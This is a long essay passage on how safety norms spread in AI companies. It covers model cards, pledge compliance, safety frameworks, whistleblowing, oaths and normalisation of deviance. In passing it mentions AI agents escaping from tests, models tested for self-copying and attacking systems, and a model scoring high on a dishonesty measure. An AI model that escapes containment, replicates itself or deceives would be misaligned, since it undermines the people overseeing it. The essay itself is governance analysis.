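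Barak and Marks worked for xAI's competitors, so they had something to gain from embarrassing it. But they also made it harder for their own employers to skip a report later. Their argument suited conditional followers, like those in the traffic-light experiments, because it presented xAI as an exception. Complaining that the whole industry was giving up on safety reports might have made other companies feel freer to stop.

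xAI clearly changed its practice on model cards after it released Grok 4. It published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) six weeks after the release, followed by the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September, the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November and the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) the next April. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, the day the model was released, and xAI corrected several of its test results five days later.

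Criticism may not be the only reason. The European Union's code of practice, which xAI signed, came out in July 2025, and California passed SB 53 that September. xAI states in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) that it complies with the Californian law. That law took effect only in January 2026, so it does not easily explain the 2025 cards, although the European code might. Since then, xAI has had legal reasons to document its safety work whatever rival researchers think, so the later cards are weaker evidence of a norm.

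A company can also publish a test result and then ignore it. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI set a limit of 50 per cent on a measure of dishonesty, and a week later announced Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. In the model card, xAI argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields and that few people would use it as a general assistant, but did not acknowledge breaking its own limit. Outsiders could detect the breach only because xAI had followed the norm of publishing its results.

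### How many pledges companies kept

The White House pledges covered much more than safety reports. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided them into 30 specific actions and searched for public evidence that each of the 16 signatories had taken them by the end of 2024. The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple scored lowest with 13.

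Companies kept some parts of the pledges far more often than others.

| Action | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report how people should not use it | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

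Every company reported its model's abilities, which also helps advertise the model. Hardly any showed that they had given their safety teams enough resources or authority, a step that could delay a launch. Companies scored an average of 17 per cent on protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero on a pledge may still have kept it, because Wang and her co-authors counted only what companies had disclosed, and the companies had promised disclosure only on public reporting. A company with excellent security, for example, may have good reason to keep the details private. The pledges were also vague enough that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements. Conversely, a company could earn credit for having a suitable document even if its staff ignored it.

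The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped to spread norms, since the forum publishes advice on keeping such commitments. But its members are also among the largest AI developers, with more staff to write reports and more reason to expect scrutiny. Four of them also founded the forum in the month they signed the pledges. In the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, by contrast, companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join.

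### What companies put in their safety policies

After the Seoul summit, 12 AI companies published frontier safety policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

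These scores are low, but the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. Comparing the companies with one another better shows whether norms have spread. A company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Companies can read one another's policies and could copy a commitment in a few paragraphs, yet most have not done so.

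The gap somewhat exaggerates the differences, because picking the best of 12 policies on each criterion will always produce a higher score than a typical policy. Some companies may also have left out commitments they doubted they could keep, which is more honest than copying them. But these reasons are not enough to explain the gap on one important criterion, having an executive responsible for risk. Only Anthropic described such a role in any detail, and the median score was zero.

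Stelling and her co-authors also found that several companies measure the risk from their models relative to what competitors have already released. A company with such a rule can relax its safeguards once a rival has done so, and the rival can then cite that company. This conditional rule-following by companies can lower the standard for all of them without any of them breaking a rule. Most policies also use phrases such as "as appropriate" at the points where a company would have to decide whether to pause.

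These scores rate only written policies, and Stelling and her co-authors warn that companies may do more or less than their policies say. The case of Grok Code Fast 1 shows that a company can do less. A company could also have a vague policy but careful staff.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, grades companies on a wider range of evidence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute gave Anthropic a C+, gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. The institute also concluded that the largest companies had weakened important commitments. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh, even though xAI was by then publishing model cards.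 The grades depend on the institute's view of what a good company should do, but they suggest that a company can adopt one visible norm without adopting the others.

### Pledges and state rules in China

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of AI safety commitments. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including by attacking them as a hostile user would. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, which also called for closer assessment of how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields".

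On paper, these promises resemble those that American companies made to the White House, but a state-backed industry alliance organised the first set. Much of what the companies promised also overlaps with what the government already requires. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to register public-facing models that could influence public opinion, and to pass a security assessment before releasing them. They must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values" and does not discriminate. A national standard issued in 2025, recommended but not compulsory, covers 31 categories of risk.

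A Chinese company therefore has a strong reason to test its models even if none of its employees care about the norm. But the state's tests mostly cover forbidden content and ordinary security problems, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators also require tests for catastrophic risks. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit institution, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, proposed a voluntary framework for such risks. A developer following it would add safeguards when a model approached a "yellow line" and might restrict the model's development or release if it crossed a "red line".

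The norm of public reporting seems to have only partly spread to China. Barak counted DeepSeek among the companies that publish model cards, but Zhang and colleagues write that it has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and attack computer systems, and not published the results.

Western scoring systems can make this difference look like carelessness. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave failing grades to DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Zhipu, but cautioned that self-governance and information-sharing are "far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture" and that China relies on them less because it has regulations. The regulatory explanation seems safer than the cultural one. As with Fukushima, institutions can account for much of what people attribute to national culture, and a company that has to satisfy a regulator in private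 has less need to reassure the public.

Very little is known about norms inside Chinese AI companies. The pledges and regulations do not show whether an engineer would delay a launch over a failed test, or whether her colleagues would think less of her for hiding it. Leaked messages, public resignations and disclosed lapses provide at least some evidence about norms in American companies. Without similar evidence from China, it is unclear whether Chinese engineers share these norms.

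### Employees who organise across companies

Employees can spread norms that their employers have not adopted. In March 2026, nearly 1,000 people at Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. In July, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling on the industry to slow down together.

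The July letter is good evidence that many people at competing companies share a concern about the pace of development. An engineer could also sign it without a conflict of loyalties, because she was not asking her own company to fall behind. But signing with 1,200 others is much less risky than stopping a test alone when a manager wants the results. The letter is therefore weak evidence of how the signatories behave when a safety rule gets in their way.

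Google's history suggests that employee pressure can work without having a lasting effect. In 2018 the company gave up a Pentagon contract after a staff petition. It has since lifted its restrictions on military AI and signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose. The earlier decision depended on managers' willingness to give way, and the petitioners could not bind later managers.

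### Lifetime bans on criticism at Google DeepMind

In October 2026 two researchers who had resigned over Google's military work revealed that their contracts with Google DeepMind banned them for life from criticising the company. Sofia Liguori told the BBC about the ban, and Andreas Kirsch published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. Colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging system, where some posted an emoji of "1984", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

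In May 2024, after a public scandal, OpenAI had promised to stop enforcing similar terms. Google apparently did not check its own contracts then, which suggests that companies do not readily learn norms from one another's embarrassments. Kirsch says he formally raised the matter in September 2026 and nothing changed. After the publicity, a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google also dropped the lifetime part from contracts for new employees, but left existing contracts as they were.

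In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 already voids any part of an agreement that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that disclosing the information is in the public interest and that it tends to show a specified kind of failure, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. A researcher who reveals that a dangerous model can escape from its test machines would have a good claim to protection, but one who says that Google should not work with armed forces would have a weaker claim because that work may be lawful.

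A clause can deter people from speaking out even if it is void. Suppose a former employee thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Google would sue her, and that her defence would cost £200,000 in fees and lost work even if she won. Speaking out would then cost her £10,000 on average. Google's promise not to enforce the clause should lower her estimate of the risk, but she would be safer if Google deleted it. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that one employee told The Washington Post that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people".

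Protection also depends on where someone works. SB 53 protects employees in California but not a researcher in London, so an engineer who changes countries may lose the legal protection that made it safe to speak frankly. In both places the law is much clearer about reporting a specific danger or breach than about telling the public that the whole company is moving too fast, which was Jacob Coxon's complaint when he left Anthropic.

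### How many people keep quiet?

In October 2026 the website Tech.co reported on a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, which found that 82 per cent of AI workers had kept silent about safety concerns in internal meetings. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 42 per cent gave fear of being blacklisted as a reason, and 40 per cent feared losing shares in their company.

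The agency's figure of 82 per cent is too weak to rely on. It is unclear how many people the agency asked, how it found them, or whether any worked at the companies that build the most capable models. The question covered concerns about a product's capability or accuracy as well as its safety, so someone who once kept quiet about an exaggerated sales demonstration would count among the 82 per cent. The reasons people gave are plausible, though, and they fit what OpenAI's former employees have said.

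A survey by AIWI, the whistleblower support group, has better safeguards. It is anonymous, and Coventry University's ethics board approved it. But people with complaints are more likely to answer, and respondents do not have to name their employer, so the survey may not show whether staff at one company speak up more than staff at another. Researchers would need several companies to let them question a random sample of employees to make that comparison.

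### Is AI development a profession?

AI researchers have some of the habits of a profession. They criticise bad practice at rival firms, sign letters with competitors' staff and partly agree on what good practice is. In GovAI's *New Survey*, 51 experts from laboratories, universities and civil society rated 50 statements about what developers of highly capable AI should do, and they broadly agreed on many safety practices. The survey went to 92 people, and those most interested in safety may have been the most likely to reply. Endorsing a practice is also much easier than following it before a launch.

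AI development lacks most of the institutions that make medicine or law a profession. Nobody needs a licence to train a powerful model. The ACM's code of ethics had no measurable effect when researchers tested it, and AI developers do not have to belong to the ACM. No professional body can expel someone for falsifying a safety test. Criticism like Barak's mostly embarrasses the company, and the person who approved the release may suffer no consequences.

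A licence would give an engineer more to lose by signing for work falsely. Suppose her manager wants her to sign for a network check that nobody has done, and refusing would cost her $40,000 in bonus and prospects. If there is a 2 per cent chance that someone discovers the false signature, and the penalty is $50,000, signing costs her only $1,000 on average. If she could also lose a licence worth $3 million in future earnings, the average cost would rise to $61,000, and she would refuse even without any sense of duty. She could also tell her manager that he was asking her to risk her career, which is easier than telling him she does not trust his judgement.

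Licensing would also create difficulties. A licensing body needs settled standards, but AI companies still disagree about which tests to run and what results should stop a release. Established researchers could use licences to keep out competitors or people whose views they dislike. Severe penalties can also lead people to hide mistakes, as they did among the missile officers at Malmstrom, despite their profession's explicit code of honour.

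Without such a body, being able to change jobs easily protects careless people as well as careful ones. A researcher dismissed for raising concerns can look for work at a rival that values her judgement. An engineer who signed off on checks she never made can move just as easily, and her new employer may never find out.

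## What the cases have in common and how to design safety norms

No licensing body sets standards for AI developers, so a company that wants its staff to follow safety rules has to create the right conditions itself. Nine of the cases described so far suggest what those conditions are.

| Case | Number of rules | Could people keep them? | Could colleagues see who did? | Main loyalty | Was it safe to speak up? | Outside checks | Result |
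|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE | Many, on one subject | Yes, if the submarine waited | Yes, in signed records | Crews at sea | Formal routes existed | Separate audit office | Lost no certified submarine in 50 years |
| Missile crews | Few | Not the unofficial standard of perfection | Yes, so cheating spread | Fellow officers | No | Weak | Nearly half of one base's launch officers cheated or kept quiet |
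| Army training | Over 100 | No | Partly | Soldiers and unit | Rarely | Few | Routine false reports |
| American nuclear plants | Many | Apparently | Yes, through rankings | Plant and industry | Expected, not always safe | INPO and the NRC | 20 years of improvement |
| TEPCO | Official minimum | Yes | Unclear | Company and industry | Doubtful | Captured regulator | Three meltdowns |
| NUMMI | Many, written by teams | Yes | Yes, on the line | Team and company | Yes | Few | Most productive US car assembly plant |
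| Responsible Care | Over 100 | Yes, they were vague | Hardly | Own company | Unclear | None before 2002 | Members improved no faster than others |
| OpenAI | Many | Often clashed with release dates | Partly | Mission, company and chief executive | Disputed | Limited | Set warnings aside, later paused training |
| Anthropic | Many | Mostly; it dropped the hardest | Partly | Mission and company | Fairly safe internally | Limited | Disclosed lapses, missed three break-ins |

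Some of these entries are rough judgements, and with nine cases and six possible causes, some patterns will be coincidences. Still, in SUBSAFE, at the American nuclear plants and at NUMMI, people could keep the rules, and someone other than the person doing the work could tell whether they had. Neither condition seems to be enough alone. Chemical companies could easily keep the vague promises of Responsible Care, but nobody outside the companies checked whether they did.

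### Rules that people can keep

A company should have few enough rules that its staff can follow all of them. When rules take more time than people have, as they did in the US Army, staff learn that they can sign for things they haven't done. But the missile officers had few rules and still cheated, so whether an honest person can meet every requirement in a bad week is a better test than the number of rules. An AI company could measure how long its checks take during a launch, and simplify an old rule whenever a new one pushes the total above the hours available.

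The people who must follow a rule should help write it. They know which steps are useless, and they find it harder to dismiss a procedure they had a say in. NUMMI's teams wrote their own procedures and followed them closely. But people who write their own rules can make them too easy, as the chemical companies did. Someone with no stake in the release date could therefore set the standard, roughly as SUBSAFE's technical authority does, and staff could decide how to meet it.

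### Loyalty and example

Loyalty to a leader is unreliable because what the leader wants can change within a day. Loyalty to colleagues helped the missile officers cheat. SUBSAFE's trainers instead remind staff of the people who died on Thresher, which ties each form to the sailors who depend on it. Anthropic's case shows the limit of this approach, because staff who want to protect the public may decide that the public needs their company to stay ahead. Telling staff that safety matters will not settle that conflict, so a company also has to explain who could suffer if someone breaks a particular rule, and make clear that staying ahead of a rival does not justify breaking it.

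Colleagues should be able to see one another comply, since many people, like the conditional followers in the traffic-light experiments, follow a rule only if they think others do. Seeing others break a rule can also spread breaches, as it probably did at Malmstrom. If most staff skip a check, the company should fix the rule before making compliance visible. It should then show whether people did the check, not their scores, because public scores give people a reason to cheat.

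### Objections that managers have to answer

Stop authority works best if a manager who wants to continue has to answer the objection in writing. She then cannot simply ignore a warning, and the decision is recorded as hers if it proves wrong. The OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring had no right to a written answer. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them to someone outside the chain of command of the people who want to ship.

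At Van Nuys, workers had cords to stop the line, but supervisors told them to keep it running. A formal right to object is worth little if using it annoys the person who decides your pay. Some objections will be mistaken, but if staff raised 50 a year and each took half an hour to answer, the total would be 25 hours, which is little time for a company that releases several models a year. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) go further and want organisations to reward "curmudgeons", meaning pathologically critical thinkers.

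### Checks and penalties

Independent verification makes breaches more likely to be discovered, and it reassures careful people that others are not getting away with carelessness. SUBSAFE's auditors helped to expose the programme's drift in the 1980s before it led to the loss of a submarine. But a checker can be independent only in name, as Japan's regulator was. Barkett and colleagues give the American example of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed. Boeing's own employees did much of the aircraft's safety analysis, which the aviation regulator nominally oversaw.

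In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth. For now, auditors depend heavily on employees who are willing to be frank.

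A company can encourage frankness by reserving severe penalties for concealment rather than honest mistakes. American pilots report errors to NASA under a system that follows this principle, and Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar one for AI. But a company cannot drop every other penalty. The UN diplomats in New York parked illegally more often as they learned that they would not be punished. If a company forgives every error, some people will call deliberate shortcuts errors. A person who knowingly skips a check and admits it the next morning should probably lose permission to run tests for a while but keep her job.

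### Do oaths make people honest?

An oath seems an easy way to apply several of these principles at once, because it ties loyalty to a rule and colleagues can watch one another swear it. *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* (Young, 2025) describes a trial in which Janis Zickfeld of Aarhus University and colleagues tested 21 oaths on more than 21,000 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money online, then declared their income and paid 35 per cent tax on it. They could lie without risk, and about a quarter did.

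Ten of the oaths made people more honest and 11 had no effect. The best one cut the share of tax lost from 21 per cent to 11.6 per cent. It referred specifically to reporting income from the task just finished, whereas statements such as "I am an honest person" had no effect. Oaths also worked slightly better when people took them just before declaring their income, and typing out the best one worked better than ticking a box. Because its result was the best of 21, it was probably partly luck, and another trial might find a smaller effect. The oath's effect also had to last only a few minutes.

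Other experiments suggest smaller effects. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports that an oath cut the odds of dishonesty by about a fifth. If half of a group would lie without the oath, about 44 per cent would lie with it. In one of the experiments, the oath made people less honest. Commitment to another person had no effect on honesty, which is some further reason to tie loyalty to a rule rather than to a person.

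*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* reports that an oath reduced dishonest messages from 56 to 41 per cent, although the evidence for the overall drop was weak. The oath worked much better against lies that hurt the other player than against lies that benefited both players. Oaths may therefore be less useful to AI companies, because an engineer who signs off on a check that nobody did may be benefiting her whole team.

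### The Dutch bankers' oath

Since 2015, everyone who works at a Dutch bank has had to swear an oath or make a solemn promise to, among other things, put customers' interests at the centre, obey the rules and act openly. Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, sent trained people posing as customers to 201 bank branches. Each asked how to pay for an €8,000 car and mentioned savings of €12,000. Paying from savings would leave €4,000, and a standard Dutch calculator recommended a reserve of €3,800, so the customer could buy the car without a loan. A loan would cost the customer more but benefit the bank.

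| What the customer asked first | Advisers who favoured the loan |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 of 67 (46%) |
| How the bank protects its clients' interests | 24 of 67 (36%) |
| What the bankers' oath is for | 20 of 67 (30%) |

The law required all these advisers to take the oath, so the 46 per cent measures how they behaved some time after swearing it. There was no group of unsworn advisers for comparison, so nobody can tell whether the figure would have been higher without the oath. A question reminding advisers of the oath did seem to help. Weitzel and Kirchler think it did more than draw attention to customers' interests, because the question about clients had no statistically clear effect. But the results for the two questions differed by only four advisers, too few to support that conclusion. A customer who knows about the oath may also seem more likely to complain. Weitzel and Kirchler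 cite earlier undercover research in which customers who appeared financially sophisticated got better advice.

Banks rarely provide such reminders. DNB's *Uitkomsten onderzoek beroepseed*, the Dutch central bank's 2021 survey of 23 financial institutions, found that they took the ceremony seriously but almost never explicitly used the oath to guide conduct afterwards. One had its staff sign a mirror at the entrance. None of the eight banks surveyed reported that anyone had refused the oath, so it did not help them identify careless people. DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016) mentions a study in which two-thirds of financial staff who had sworn the oath did not feel bound by it.

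A disciplinary body can fine bankers who break the oath up to €25,000 or ban them from the profession for up to three years. Herregodts, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluatie tuchtrecht bankmedewerkers*, concluded that this system had contributed little to either learning or correction. It mostly dealt with obvious misconduct, such as looking into people's accounts without a reason, by staff who served customers directly. It therefore taught bankers little about hard cases, and 74 per cent of survey respondents did not know its rulings. Public trust in Dutch banks rose from 26 per cent in 2014 to 59 per cent in 2024, but too much else changed in that time to tell how much the disciplinary system helped.

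### An oath for AI developers

Several people have proposed oaths for AI. Suskind (2025), a surgeon, models hers on the doctors' oath in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*. Gams (2025) has proposed an Oath of Researchers and Developers, and Drake (2026), in *Why does the world need an AI Oath?*, describes one he is developing at Oxford. Judging by Zickfeld's trial, a general vow to do no harm would probably change little, but a declaration at the moment of decision has a better chance of working. Before an agent test, for example, the second person could type: "I have checked what this machine can reach since its settings last changed."

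In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes that, besides taking an oath, AI engineers should become a profession and gain some of the control over information and design that companies now hold. According to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*, she would also require a licence, as for doctors and lawyers. The Dutch experience with disciplining bankers supports her view that engineers need more control. Herregodts and colleagues report that critics thought bank staff had too little autonomy for a system modelled on independent professions. An engineer who swears to prevent harm but cannot delay a launch would also have too little autonomy to be held to such a system.

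### Two days before a launch

Suppose a rule requires a second person to sign off before any agent test runs with internet access. At six in the evening, two days before a launch, an engineer needs one more test with web access, but her colleague in security has gone home. If she waits until morning, she will lose the equivalent of $12,000 in bonus and standing. The expected penalty for skipping the signature is $1,000, and her discomfort is equivalent to another $4,000, so she starts the test.

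To make the rule easier to keep, the company puts a security engineer on call until midnight during launch weeks. Getting a signature now takes 40 minutes and costs her perhaps $3,000. That is less than the $5,000 she weighs it against, so she calls the engineer. The change does not require her to be more conscientious.

At seven her manager stops by and asks when the results are coming. If she had felt bad about skipping the signature only because she thought he would disapprove, her discomfort would now disappear, and the remaining $1,000 would not be enough to stop her. But her training covered the break-in at Hugging Face, and she is thinking of the strangers whose servers an agent might reach. A shared screen lists the week's other tests with two names beside each, so she knows that a rumour about another team skipping signatures is false. In the spring she helped limit the rule to tests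 with internet access, so she finds it hard to tell herself that it is pointless paperwork.

The on-call engineer finds that the test machine can reach the company's password store, and refuses to sign. The launch manager thinks this is harmless. Under the old system, the more senior person would have won the argument. Now the test stays off until an executive outside the launch team explains in writing why the objection is wrong. The executive may prefer to let someone fix the settings rather than write that explanation at ten at night.

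The company also has to know whether people sign carefully. It could occasionally plant a fault in a test set-up, with the machine disconnected, and see who notices. Suppose each signer meets five planted faults a year. Someone who misses 80 per cent of faults is almost certain to miss at least one (1 − 0.2⁵), but someone who misses only 10 per cent still has a 41 per cent chance of doing so (1 − 0.9⁵). Punishing a single miss would punish many careful people, so the company should look for repeated misses.

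Finally, suppose the engineer realises that she opened the connection before the signature came through. If admitting a mistake cost her $20,000, she would have a strong reason to keep quiet. Under the new system, she faces an awkward hour if she admits it and could lose her job if she hides it. She reports it, and someone disconnects the machine after ten minutes instead of the next morning.

### Challenger and drift within the rules

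These calculations assume that the engineer knows when she is breaking a rule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance to explain a disaster in which people did not think they were doing anything wrong. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger the next morning because they feared that freezing weather would stop the rubber seals in its booster rockets from working. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

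Engineers had openly recorded damage to the seals on earlier flights. Each time a shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, and eventually those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was unsafe. The run of successes was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a rocket with a 1 in 25 chance of failing on each launch has a 44 per cent chance of completing 20 launches without a failure.

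Barkett and colleagues argue that the same could happen at AI companies even if they complete every safety process. They identify four causes: pressure to release products, false reassurance from past success, information that does not reach the people who decide, and weak outside oversight. In the inequality *pF* + *D* > *G*, the discomfort *D* is zero for someone in this position because she does not see that she is breaking a rule, so training her to feel guiltier about breaking rules would not help.

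Several of the design principles do help because they do not depend on her noticing a problem. Outside auditors can compare current practice with the written standard, and planted faults can reveal that a check has stopped working before an accident does. Barkett and colleagues also want companies to require fresh evidence that each new model is safe, whatever happened with the last one. But Kroll and colleagues point out that accidents can happen even when everything works as intended, so a company must also look for gaps in its rules. One method is the pre-mortem, in which a team imagines before a launch that the launch has ended in disaster and works out which decisions could have caused it.

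It is hard to tell whether AI companies are already drifting. Barkett and colleagues chose three well-documented disasters, which show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. They accept that they have no proof of drift in AI, and suggest checking whether companies revise their safety policies after new safety findings, which would indicate learning, or after competitors' moves, which would indicate drift. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause fits both, since the company cited unclear test results as well as politics and competition.

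### Can a company install a safety culture?

Another objection is that managers cannot install a culture, because it grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power. The Navy created SUBSAFE after 129 people died, and American utilities founded INPO after a meltdown. GM copied NUMMI's cords at Van Nuys without changing what supervisors wanted.

David Manheim, a researcher who has written about safety culture in AI, argues that the field lacks many of the conditions that helped other industries:

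- People in AI do not agree about what the risks are.
- Most of the risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on others, so staff do not get the constant reminders that come with personal danger.
- Checklists and drills work best for hazards that people face now, and few AI risks are of that kind.
- AI took its habits from universities, where few researchers consider the dangers of their work, and from start-ups that value speed.
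- Airlines and nuclear operators know that a safety problem can stop everything, whereas AI companies do not put safety above profit.
- AI companies do not hire people who care about safety culture.

AI companies cannot simply copy SUBSAFE, partly because their staff do not face personal danger, while SUBSAFE's designers and managers often go to sea on a submarine's trials. But events in 2026 have weakened some of Manheim's other points. Agents escaping from tests are a present hazard, and a network check is the kind of routine that Manheim says most AI risks do not allow. OpenAI and Anthropic also temporarily stopped some valuable work after their incidents. Where routines are not enough, Manheim suggests that companies could use audits, attacks on their own systems and methods for anticipating future risks, but he warns that audits become box-ticking if people do not care about safety.

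Managers cannot order people to care, but they can change who may stop a test, whom the company promotes and how it treats someone who reports bad news. Toyota did this at NUMMI with mostly former GM workers, though it had experienced leaders and time to start slowly.

Power is harder to deal with, because an executive who grants stop authority can take it away when a launch is late. A company can make stop authority harder to withdraw by writing it into employment contracts and agreements with outside assessors, so that removing it requires someone else's consent. The company could also grant the authority well before a launch, when executives do not yet know whose project it will delay.
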